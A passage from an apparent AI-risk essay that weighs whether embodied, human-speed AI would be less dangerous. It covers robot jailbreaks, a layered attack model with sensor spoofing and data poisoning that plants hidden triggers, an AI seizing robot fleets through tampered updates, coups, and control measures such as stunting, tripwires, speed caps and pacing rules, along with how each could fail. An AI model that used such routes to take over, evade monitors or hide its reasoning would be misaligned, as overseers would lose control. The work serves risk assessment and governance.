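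| Economic | Owners of robot fleets stop needing workers, and so stop listening to them | AI can replace manual work as well as office work |
| Social | A peacekeeping robot treats people differently because of their skin color | Prejudice can lead directly to injury |

Researchers have found that robot dogs and driving assistants run by language models can be jailbroken, which means that someone can word a request so that the model ignores its safety training. Robots can also hurt people when nobody intends it, for instance if a swarm of robots gets stuck and runs someone over while trying to free itself.

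Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these risks extend ones that software already poses. For example, phones record people at home, and a hiring program can discriminate. Their paper also deals mainly with civilian robots. For catastrophic risk, the most important things robot bodies add are physical force and the power that comes with owning it. Perlo and colleagues suggest that concentrating this power could eventually make a coup possible.

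### How a digital fault becomes a physical one

A robot can understand an instruction perfectly and still do something dangerous. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe robots whose plans made sense as answers to a request but involved switching on tools in an unsafe order. They argue that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a robot safer, because reasoning in words leaves out friction, weight and timing. A movement that is safe with a dry cup can be unsafe with a wet one. Small errors also grow, since each action changes what the robot sees next. Robots often keep going when they are unsure instead of slowing down to look again.

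Attackers can cause such failures deliberately. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers: the sensors and motors, the software that passes messages between parts, the model that makes decisions, and the online services that train and update the model. The paper gives three examples of how a problem in one layer leads to physical harm.

| Where it starts | What happens next | Physical result |
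|---|---|---|
| Sensors | An attacker fires laser pulses at a car's distance sensor, and the car detects an obstacle that isn't there | The car brakes suddenly |
| Message software | An intruder's program joins the robot's internal network and sends a false speed command | A motor exceeds its safe limits |
| Training data | A corrupted example plants a hidden behavior in the model, and a particular scene later triggers it | The robot does something dangerous, perhaps months later and far away |

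Someone who dazzles a robot's sensor usually has to be nearby and affects one machine at a time. Corrupted training data or a tampered update could affect every robot that uses the same model, so these attacks matter most for a takeover. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, had built 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If robots like these all take updates from their manufacturer, an AI system that could alter one update might gain control of thousands of them without building any.

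The same weaknesses would help people fight hostile robots. A laser that makes a car detect an obstacle that isn't there could also stop a robot at a doorway.

### Soldiers and police who can refuse

The soldiers and police that dictators rely on can refuse to obey. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, one leader or a small group could seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

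Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, makes a broader version of the argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers as well as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Binder points out that rulers who get their revenue from oil can already ignore their people, and often do. Full automation could put every government in that position.

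This danger doesn't depend on AI being misaligned or thinking quickly. A robot that guards a palace or breaks up a protest only has to be about as quick as the guard or police officer it replaces. Giving AI bodies and slowing it to human speed would therefore not prevent this way of gaining power, and might make it easier, because a government without robots still has to find people to make its arrests.

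Human soldiers are an unreliable check on a ruler, and many have fired on crowds when ordered to. Developers could also train military robots to refuse unlawful orders, and the robots might then refuse more dependably than people do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. As long as robots need human mechanics, a ruler also still depends on people who can refuse, although there might be far fewer mechanics than the soldiers the robots replaced.

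Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-controlled drones for killing people already existed, but armies did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

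Armed forces are moving faster than the negotiators. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs. It aims for the command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts' deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Even a binding treaty might not prevent a coup, because rules about how armies use weapons in war don't necessarily limit how many of those weapons one leader can control at home.

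### What humanoid robots could do in 2026

Drones can kill people, but they can't maintain a power station. An AI could do that only with machines that can do most of what human hands do, and humanoid robots are the best-known attempt to build them.

Most of the humanoid robots sold in 2026 work outside factories and warehouses. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. Over 60% went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Factories received 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode (2026) reports a lower total of about 19,100, but says that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. The breakdowns may differ partly because the two sources classify uses differently. For example, renting out a dancing robot is both entertainment and a commercial use.

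Humanoid robot shipments for the first nine months passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's later figures. Robots that serve visitors in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the recent growth. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse robots are still mostly in trials, though some of AgiBot's already load machines and help with assembly.

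The best demonstrations are impressive but narrow. Robots have run half-marathons and unpacked groceries they had little preparation for. *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Toyota showed a robot called ELEY that folded T-shirts almost perfectly after about 1,500 training attempts over two weeks. A person learns this in a few tries, but each person has to learn it separately. If Toyota can copy the skill from one robot to others as a file, 1,500 attempts is a small number for training a whole fleet.

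Folding shirts at a company's own event is also weak evidence that a robot could find and fix a conveyor belt fault in the middle of the night. IT之家 notes that shops open around the clock reveal reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. AgiBot itself told Global Times that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

Headlines about robots can also mislead. Toyota expects to need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most will be ordinary industrial machines, many replacing old equipment, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). The company has not yet approved a budget for them.

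### Counting, finding and stopping robots

Robots are easier to track than copies of a leaked AI model. Nobody knows how many copies are running, because anyone with enough chips can start another without telling anybody. But five companies made 86% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, so their sales records would show who bought most of them. Chinese companies made more than 97%, according to TechNode, so the Chinese government could cut off nearly all new supply, though that might not reassure other governments.

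Some of the rules that would help people find and stop robots already exist. Perlo and colleagues describe several:

- The United States requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude.
- Britain requires that a drone can return safely to the ground if it fails or loses contact with its operator.
- The European Union requires emergency stops on many kinds of machine, and says that a machine must not act outside its defined task and area.

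These rules protect people best from accidents and careless owners. An AI system planning a takeover could switch off its drones' transmitters, and armed forces would probably not want weapons that broadcast their location. Anyone who steals the codes for a remote off switch could also disable a country's robots all at once. And people may hesitate to use the switch if the robots are running hospitals and delivering food.

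A robot's physical needs are harder to get around than rules. Timothy B. Lee expects that a prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery, so it couldn't get far from a charger. Cutting off the electricity would stop a fleet of such robots within hours, while a besieged human army can last for weeks on stored food. The fleet would also need a steady supply of motors, batteries and joints from factories that people could blockade or bomb.

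However, a body lets an AI defend itself physically. Software can only stop a technician from unplugging its server by persuading the technician not to, but armed robots could guard the server, the charger and the power station. People would therefore have the best chance of stopping a hostile robot population while it was still small and unarmed, when it would also look least threatening.

### How long 100 million robots would take

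Manufacturing is the other main limit. If output doubles every year, the time needed to reach a given level is

$$\text{years} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target yearly output}}{\text{present yearly output}}\right)$$

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so a starting figure of 10,000 a year was roughly right. Counterpoint Research projects more than 50,000 for 2026, about three times its count for 2025.

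| Starting output per year | Growth | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles every year | 13.3 |
| 50,000 | Doubles every year | 11.0 |
| 50,000 | Triples every year, as in 2026 | 6.9 |

Multiplying the starting figure by five shortens the timeline by only a little over two years, while tripling each year instead of doubling shortens it by four. Forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, about ten times the 2026 figure, whereas annual doubling would produce a 16-fold increase.

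Amodei's hypothetical "country of geniuses" has 50 million AI inhabitants. If manufacturers built 50,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would need about ten years to give each inhabitant a body. A company with enough spare chips could start another million copies of a model on the same day. Chips also have to be manufactured, but millions already exist, compared with only tens of thousands of humanoid robots.

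Breakdowns matter less while production is growing this quickly. If every robot lasted only a year, the fleet would consist of the latest year's output, which is about half of all the robots ever made, so it would reach 50 million one year later than if none broke down. Breakdowns become a much bigger problem once growth stops and the factories can only replace worn-out robots, or once a war destroys some of the factories.

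### The case for an industrial explosion

Growth may be faster than annual doubling if AI can do the work of everyone in the supply chain. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI would speed up production first by directing human workers, and then further by staffing factories with robots. Binder has since estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machinery an aluminum smelter needs. He adds the robots and chips that would replace the workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together while supplying one another. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it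 would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. A second car factory is useless without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. An economy that builds its own workers can put most of its output into growth. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology and would apply equally to robots that think no faster than people.

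He expects a slower start, because the factories that would build the robots don't exist yet. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in the next two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Going from 50,000 a year to 20 million in four years would mean doubling about every five and a half months. Robot makers could do that only if they took over factories, workers and materials from other industries.

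There are wartime precedents for a rapid increase in robot production. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo points out that American car factories switched to building bombers in the Second World War. He also guesses that Ukraine went from making a few hundred drones a year to several million within a few years of Russia's invasion. That would be roughly 10,000-fold growth, the same as going from 10,000 humanoids a year to 100 million. But a small drone is much simpler than a humanoid, and its makers could buy parts that the electronics industry already produced in bulk.

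Companies would also have a financial incentive to use robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. This assumes that the robot works around the clock and replaces about four people working in shifts. If it replaced one person working 40 hours a week, it would pay for itself in 25 weeks, which would still attract almost any investor.

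The premise is the weakest point. Binder starts from AI that can do any remote job, and argues that it could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes tasks that need spatial reasoning and quick control. He thinks hardware is not the obstacle, because an intelligent system can manage with a crude hand, as amputees do when they farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. This is a good answer to Lee's worry about robot hands, though those amputees also have a shoulder, an elbow and a lifetime's practice at handling things.

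Binder's figures also weaken Lee's point about frequent robot breakdowns. He finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. A robot that wears out ten times as fast costs about ten times as much per year of work, so frequent breakdowns might not slow growth much either. Breakdowns would still be a serious problem if nobody could keep a robot working long enough to finish a job.

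The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables don't show when AI will be good enough to run a mine or whether voters will let it. Binder thinks regulation would slow the explosion but could hardly stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbors. It would also be better armed. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

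These arguments suggest that building Amodei's 50 million bodies could take less than ten years. But an expansion on this scale would be very visible, and for its first few years it would depend on human builders, miners and electricians. Perlo and colleagues say governments have yet to settle whether robots should be allowed to build other robots. A rule requiring human workers at some essential stage would let people stop the growth, provided every country with the necessary factories followed it.

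### Minds that borrow bodies

Most of the limits described so far depend on each robot running its own AI onboard. Kokotajlo instead asks listeners to imagine Tesla's Optimus robots connected to a data center, where superintelligent AI steers their arms as they weld one part and then move on to the next. He expects AI to learn to do this very quickly, and thinks making enough robots would be the bigger bottleneck.

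Borrowing bodies removes some limits and leaves others in place.

| Limit | One mind in each body | Minds in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to build, power and repair the bodies | Applies | Applies |
| Destroying a body destroys the mind | Applies, if there is no backup | Doesn't apply, because the mind takes another body |
| Cutting the network stops the robots | Doesn't apply, because each robot can think for itself | Applies |
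| People have to find every robot to stop the population | Applies | Doesn't apply if they can reach the data centers |

To stop 50 million self-contained robots, people would have to track down each one or cut off electricity to all of them. A remotely controlled fleet could replace any robot that people destroyed, but they could stop the whole fleet by jamming its radio links or shutting down a few data centers. Whether the remotely controlled fleet would be easier to stop depends on how many data centers there are, who guards them and whether other computers hold copies of the model.

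Robots are likely to combine central and onboard control. Feng and colleagues describe fleets that receive updates from shared models over the internet while their own software handles movement and balance. As the chips in robots improve, more of the thinking could happen on board. Such robots could keep working after someone cut the network, and a single update sent beforehand could already have changed all their goals. Kokotajlo expects similar uniformity on a larger scale. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best models, he says, about ten minds would decide almost everything, however many bodies they had.

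## Whether holding AI to human speed would make it safer

If a handful of models controlled millions of machines, people would need time to notice what the models were doing and stop them. Limiting AI to the speed of human thought would be one way to get that time. A developer or government would have to set that limit, and someone would have to enforce it.

### Stunting and slower computers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers slowing AI down as a form of *stunting*, which means deliberately limiting a system's abilities, for instance by running it on slow hardware or keeping information from it. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the technology think tank IEET, lists stunting as one of Bostrom's four ways to control what an AI can do, along with boxing, which cuts the system off from the outside world, incentive design, and tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious.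 Developers would have to set these up before AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too late to restrain it. Bostrom also thought the right amount of stunting would be hard to find, since too much would make the AI useless and too little would let it improve itself beyond anyone's control.

Lester Leong develops the idea of slow hardware in a forum post, *Slowed ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Leong treats the power of an AI population as a product:

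$$\text{total intelligence} = \text{quality} \times \text{speed} \times \text{number of agents}$$

Developers could then raise the quality of an AI's thought and cut its speed by at least as much. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People would have no trouble keeping up with the plant.

Leong suggests running AI on computers that can't run fast, such as ones that calculate with DNA or other chemical reactions, because a lower speed setting on ordinary chips could be raised again. Developers would train a model on fast chips and then move it to the slower computer. Nobody has built a chemical computer that could run a large language model, and the AI would still be fast during training. A commenter thought it would be easier to slow AI down on standard computers, and Leong agreed that this should be possible,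 at least for testing the idea.

### What people would gain

The main benefit would be time to intervene. If a developer needed two weeks to deal with a misbehaving model, the model could do only two weeks' worth of human thinking in that time, instead of nearly four years' worth at 100 times human speed.

Holding AI to human speed could also let people correct a mistake before AI had repeated it as many times. Suppose each copy makes a harmful mistake on average once per 1,000 hours of its own thinking time, and its developer needs a week to fix the cause. During that week, about one in six copies running at human speed would make the mistake, whereas each copy running at 100 times that speed would make it about 17 times.

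Holding AI to human speed would make its thinking easier to follow, but people still couldn't keep up with it. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces text about nine times as fast as a person reads. If it were slowed to the human pace of thought, 380 words a minute, it would still write faster than a person reading 240 words a minute. Reading the output of a million copies would take about 1.6 million people working without a break, so people would have to check samples or have other AI systems do the reading.

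A speed cap would also slow helpful AI, including systems that look for software flaws or do safety research. One answer is to slow only the most capable models and leave weaker, better-understood ones fast. In later comments, Leong argues that catastrophes such as engineered pathogens come at the end of long chains of physical steps, which take time and can be seen. A much faster defensive AI would therefore have chances to step in. But it would have to recognize a dangerous step taken by a smarter system. A chess beginner with an hour for each move still loses to a grandmaster with a few seconds, so extra time to think may not make up for the difference in ability.

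### A test in StarCraft

Leong tested part of the idea in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, using StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides act continuously instead of taking turns. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo played against the game's weakest built-in opponent, which follows simple rules. The model normally took about six seconds to respond, and Leong added longer and longer delays.

| Response time | Games won out of 10 |
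|---|---|
| Normal | 10 |
| 2 times as long | 10 |
| 3 times as long | 9 |
| 4 times as long | 7 |
| 5 times as long | 2 |
| 6 times as long | 0 |

The delay hardly mattered until the model took four times as long as usual, and then it quickly became disastrous. Leong says the model kept choosing sensible moves, but they came too late. This fits Sandberg's view that the effect of speed often depends on whether it crosses a threshold.

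The test was small and used an old model. A commenter pointed out that the model lost partly because nobody had trained it to play slowly, and good slow play is different from good fast play. Slowness is also a disadvantage from the start of the game, because an enemy is always about to attack. An AI system that nobody suspected wouldn't be under attack, so thinking slowly might not hurt it much until people found out what it was doing.

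### More copies instead of faster ones

A speed cap frees up chips that can run more copies of the model. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, the company could replace each AI researcher running at 50 times human speed with at least 50 running at human speed, so total output would not fall. Erdil estimates that output could rise as much as threefold if the company had been running its model at top speed.

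Leong's formula implies that 50 times as many copies would exactly cancel a 50-fold slowdown, so he wants to limit the number of agents as well. For research, this probably underestimates the cap's effect, because additional workers may help less than additional speed. If $\lambda$, the exponent for additional workers, is 0.4, the 50 slow copies would provide only about 10% as much effective labor as the one fast copy. If it is 0.7, they would provide about 31%. A speed cap alone could then slow AI research a great deal. If $\lambda$ is above one, as in the historical estimates that Chan and colleagues used, the 50 slow copies would outproduce the fast one, and the cap would speed research up. A speed cap would also do little against fraud, surveillance or mass persuasion, since millions of slow copies can easily divide that work.

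A rule would be sure to reduce total output only if it limited the number of copies or the computing power behind them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that AI companies spend on making AI more capable. It is difficult to define that work so that companies can't just relabel it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to use their remaining chips for safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

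"Human speed" is just as hard to define. A limit on tokens per second would not be enough, because a model could still get faster by learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. More capable models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, acknowledges in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A regulator would probably have to time whole tasks, and do so again for every new model.

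### Planning slowly and waiting

A plan that requires 1,000 hours of thought at human speed would take an AI about six weeks at that speed, but ten hours at 100 times that speed. The extra time gives people a better chance of catching the AI, but only if they are monitoring it and it leaves evidence. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same series of guides as *Superintelligence 5*, notes that stunting, boxing and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. Leong similarly expects that a superintelligence on slow computers would eventually find a way onto fast ones, so he sees slowness as a way to supervise and align AI while there is time.

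The speed cap could also end very suddenly. While a limit on AI is in force, unused progress builds up, and AI can catch up quickly once someone lifts or breaks the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this problem an overhang and discusses it for other limits on AI. If the capped AI ran on ordinary chips, its owner could change a setting and have fewer but much faster copies the same day. Someone who stole the model could do the same, because nothing in the file limits how fast it runs.

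Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. That seems true of limits on speed as well, because people who had worked with a slow model for several years would know much more about it by the time it ran fast.

### Who would accept a cap

Some customers already pay Anthropic six times the usual price for a faster model, so a company that capped its models' speed when its rivals didn't would lose business. OpenAI faced a similar problem in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company describes a real competitive disadvantage and complains that it can't tell whether its rivals follow comparable standards. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors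 in a filing before its stock market listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

A speed cap would be easy to check on public products, because any customer can time them. Only insiders can see how fast a company runs AI for its own research, where the company would be most tempted to cheat.

Countries face the same problem. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without losing its whole lead, because Chinese companies have less to copy when American companies hold models back. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, but the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods.

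That reassurance doesn't apply to a speed cap. American companies would still release their best models, so rivals could learn as much from them as before. A Chinese model seven months behind but running at 50 times human speed could do in a week what would take a capped American model about a year, if the Chinese model was good enough to do the work.

### How stock exchanges limit speed

Share trading has had working speed limits for years, some of which halt trading. Under rules that US regulators adopted after the 2010 flash crash, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading in a single share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

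The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic drove prices down. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that it had worked as intended. China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when halts at falls of 5% and 7% ended trading early on two of the first four trading days. The second time, trading ended within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a mathematical model to explain how this can happen. Prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. An AI system that knew what would trigger a halt might similarly hurry to finish before the halt came.

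Other limits delay orders. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fiber, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Its own computers receive prices from other exchanges without that delay, so they can update some waiting orders before a faster trader exploits an out-of-date price. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) found that traders on the London Stock Exchange raced to exploit such prices about once a minute in each leading share. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Ending them would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by an estimated 17%.

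The effects of a delay depend heavily on its design. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted traders who only posted new offers. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this helped the exempt traders and worsened conditions across the market.

IEX's delay stops fast machines from exploiting slightly slower ones, but it lasts only about a thousandth as long as a blink. Of the two measures, only the halts give people time to think. Both measures limit how quickly the traders' computers can act in the market without slowing their calculations.

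Exchanges can enforce these limits because every order passes through their computers, which record when it arrived, and because regulators supervise the exchanges. Limits on AI thinking speed would be harder to enforce because AI systems can run on any suitable computer in any country. But many of the things they might do also go through a few supervised companies, such as banks and suppliers of laboratory materials. Making large payments or unusual orders wait a day would give people time to check them, however fast the AI thought. The delay would annoy honest customers, and it wouldn't stop an AI that broke into the bank's computers instead of requesting a transfer.

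### The limits proposed in late 2026

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on how capable models become and how soon better ones follow. Those limits would let owners run any permitted model as fast as they wanted.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on November 30 on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

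Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports scores for predicting OpenAI's own code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rises from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

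In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI's proposal would limit the quality of AI systems rather than their speed, which is what Leong wants to limit. A model's perplexity is the same whether it runs at human speed or 100 times faster. OpenAI's proposal would therefore allow a million very fast copies of a model just within the limit, but not one copy of Leong's slow superintelligence.

Kaplan replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and shared Anthropic's own. But he objected that pretraining loss, which is another name for log-perplexity, doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

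| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The main reason, as Pachocki had already acknowledged, is that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A speed cap would affect reasoning models more, because they write so much before they answer. People would wait longer for their answers, but the answers would be no worse.

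Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be very capable but would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. They still support a limit on perplexity as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

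That delay is the closest of these ideas to a trading halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants "speed limits" to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

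Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. The 14-day rule would then add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts. The evaluators now working inside the company could check how Anthropic applies the exemption if it lets them see what each new model is doing during the 14 days.

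## What the human-speed, embodied case tells risk assessors

The human-speed, embodied case can help a risk assessor find out what an argument depends on. The assessor takes a danger that looks real for Amodei's country of geniuses, supposes instead that the AIs think at human speed and have bodies, and checks whether the danger remains. This check can help even though nobody seems likely to limit AI to human speed soon and the most capable models run in data centers, not in robots.

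### What remains without speed or freedom from a body

If an AI with a body and human speed of thought would still be dangerous, then concern about AI doesn't depend on it thinking faster than people or spreading across the world's computers, and people who doubt those claims would need another reason to dismiss the danger. If such an AI would not be dangerous, then the danger depends on speed, the lack of a body, or both together, and assessors should measure both rather than assume them.

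Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at these levels (the numbers are invented):

| | Disembodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 10% | 7% |
| **Human speed** | 6% | 5% |

Half of the original 10% risk remains in the human-speed, embodied case. How much of the other half is attributed to each feature depends on which is changed first. Slowing the AI down first removes four percentage points, and then giving it bodies removes one more. Giving it bodies first removes three points, and then slowing it down removes two. The order matters because some attacks need both high speed and the lack of a body, so changing either one prevents them. An assessor who attributes a share of the risk to speed should therefore say whether the AI was already embodied when its speed was changed.

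A body gives an AI system abilities as well as limits. Fifty million robots have 100 million hands, which Amodei's geniuses don't have at the start. If the human-speed, embodied case seems dangerous only because someone could arm the robots, that is no reason to worry about software in a data center, and the assessor should also check the human-speed, disembodied case. The comparison also assumes that all the robots have already been built, but manufacturers might need about ten years to make them, and people could intervene during that time.

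### Amodei's five dangers in the four cases

The table gives a judgment of how each danger changes when equally skilled AI systems of each kind replace Amodei's 50 million human geniuses.

| Danger | Fast, disembodied | Human speed, disembodied | Fast, embodied | Human speed, embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile goals | Grows: the AI can plan and break into networks before people respond | About the same: it can hide and multiply, but others have to act for it | Grows: it is as strong as the people were and plans better | Grows slightly: the robots may all want the same thing, but they need chargers and parts |
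| Misuse for destruction | Grows most: anyone with an account can use it, and it can attack networks in minutes | Grows: anyone with an account can use it | Unclear: robots have skilled hands, but their owners are easier to trace | Unclear, for the same reasons |
| Seizing power | Grows: it can watch and persuade everyone, but people still make the arrests | Grows: many copies can share the watching and persuading | Grows most: robots obey, and their commander can out-plan rivals | Grows: robots obey orders that people might refuse |
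| Economic disruption | Grows most in office work | Grows: the AI's owners collect the pay | Grows in office and manual work | Grows, especially in manual work |
| Indirect effects | Grows most: ideas come faster, though tests still take time | Grows slightly: copies don't sleep | Grows: fast researchers can run their own experiments | Grows slightly: robots don't sleep |

Hostile goals remain dangerous in every case, mainly because many copies could go wrong together. Amodei writes that all AI systems might come from a very small number of base models, and that even a few hostile copies might have weapons that are easier to attack with than to defend against. These dangers don't depend on how fast a copy thinks; speed mainly affects whether people have time to recover from a first mistake.

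**Misuse for destruction** depends little on how fast an AI thinks, at least in biology. Amodei argues that the few people with the skill to cause a plague rarely want to, because they tend to have good careers and a lot to lose. AI could give that skill to someone who does want to. He compares the help to technical support that lasts for weeks or months. Most of that time would be spent waiting for the person and the materials, so an assistant that thought at human speed could give much the same help. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models without bodies might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

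Giving AI systems bodies could reduce this danger or increase it. A robot would be easier to trace than an account with an AI company, which needs only a login, because a robot has a buyer, a serial number and an address. But Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that most disturbed people would not have the patience for months of difficult work, and a robot that did the work for them would remove that protection.

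**Seizing power** is the danger that bodies increase most. Amodei worries about four tools for doing so: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Only the weapons need bodies. Surveillance depends more on the number of copies than on their speed. If each citizen speaks 16,000 words a day, a copy that reads 240 words a minute without a break can read everything that about 21 people say, so 50 million copies can follow every word spoken by more than a billion people. Speed matters more for strategic advice, since a ruler needs only one good adviser and may need the advice before a crisis is over.

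For **economic disruption**, the amount of office work AI could take over depends on its speed. A robot that works around the clock can replace about four full-time workers, so 50 million robots at human speed could do about 200 million jobs. That is 4% of the world's 5 billion people of working age, enough to cause severe unemployment in some industries but not everywhere. At ten times human speed, 50 million disembodied copies could do the thinking of 2 billion full-time workers, or 40% of the working-age population. But they couldn't do physical work such as bricklaying, and there might not be demand for that much thinking at any price.

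The **indirect effects** of new inventions depend most on the pace of research, so they shrink more than the other dangers if AI thinks at human speed. They would still be large, because Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade relies mainly on many more talented researchers.

### Objections to the comparison

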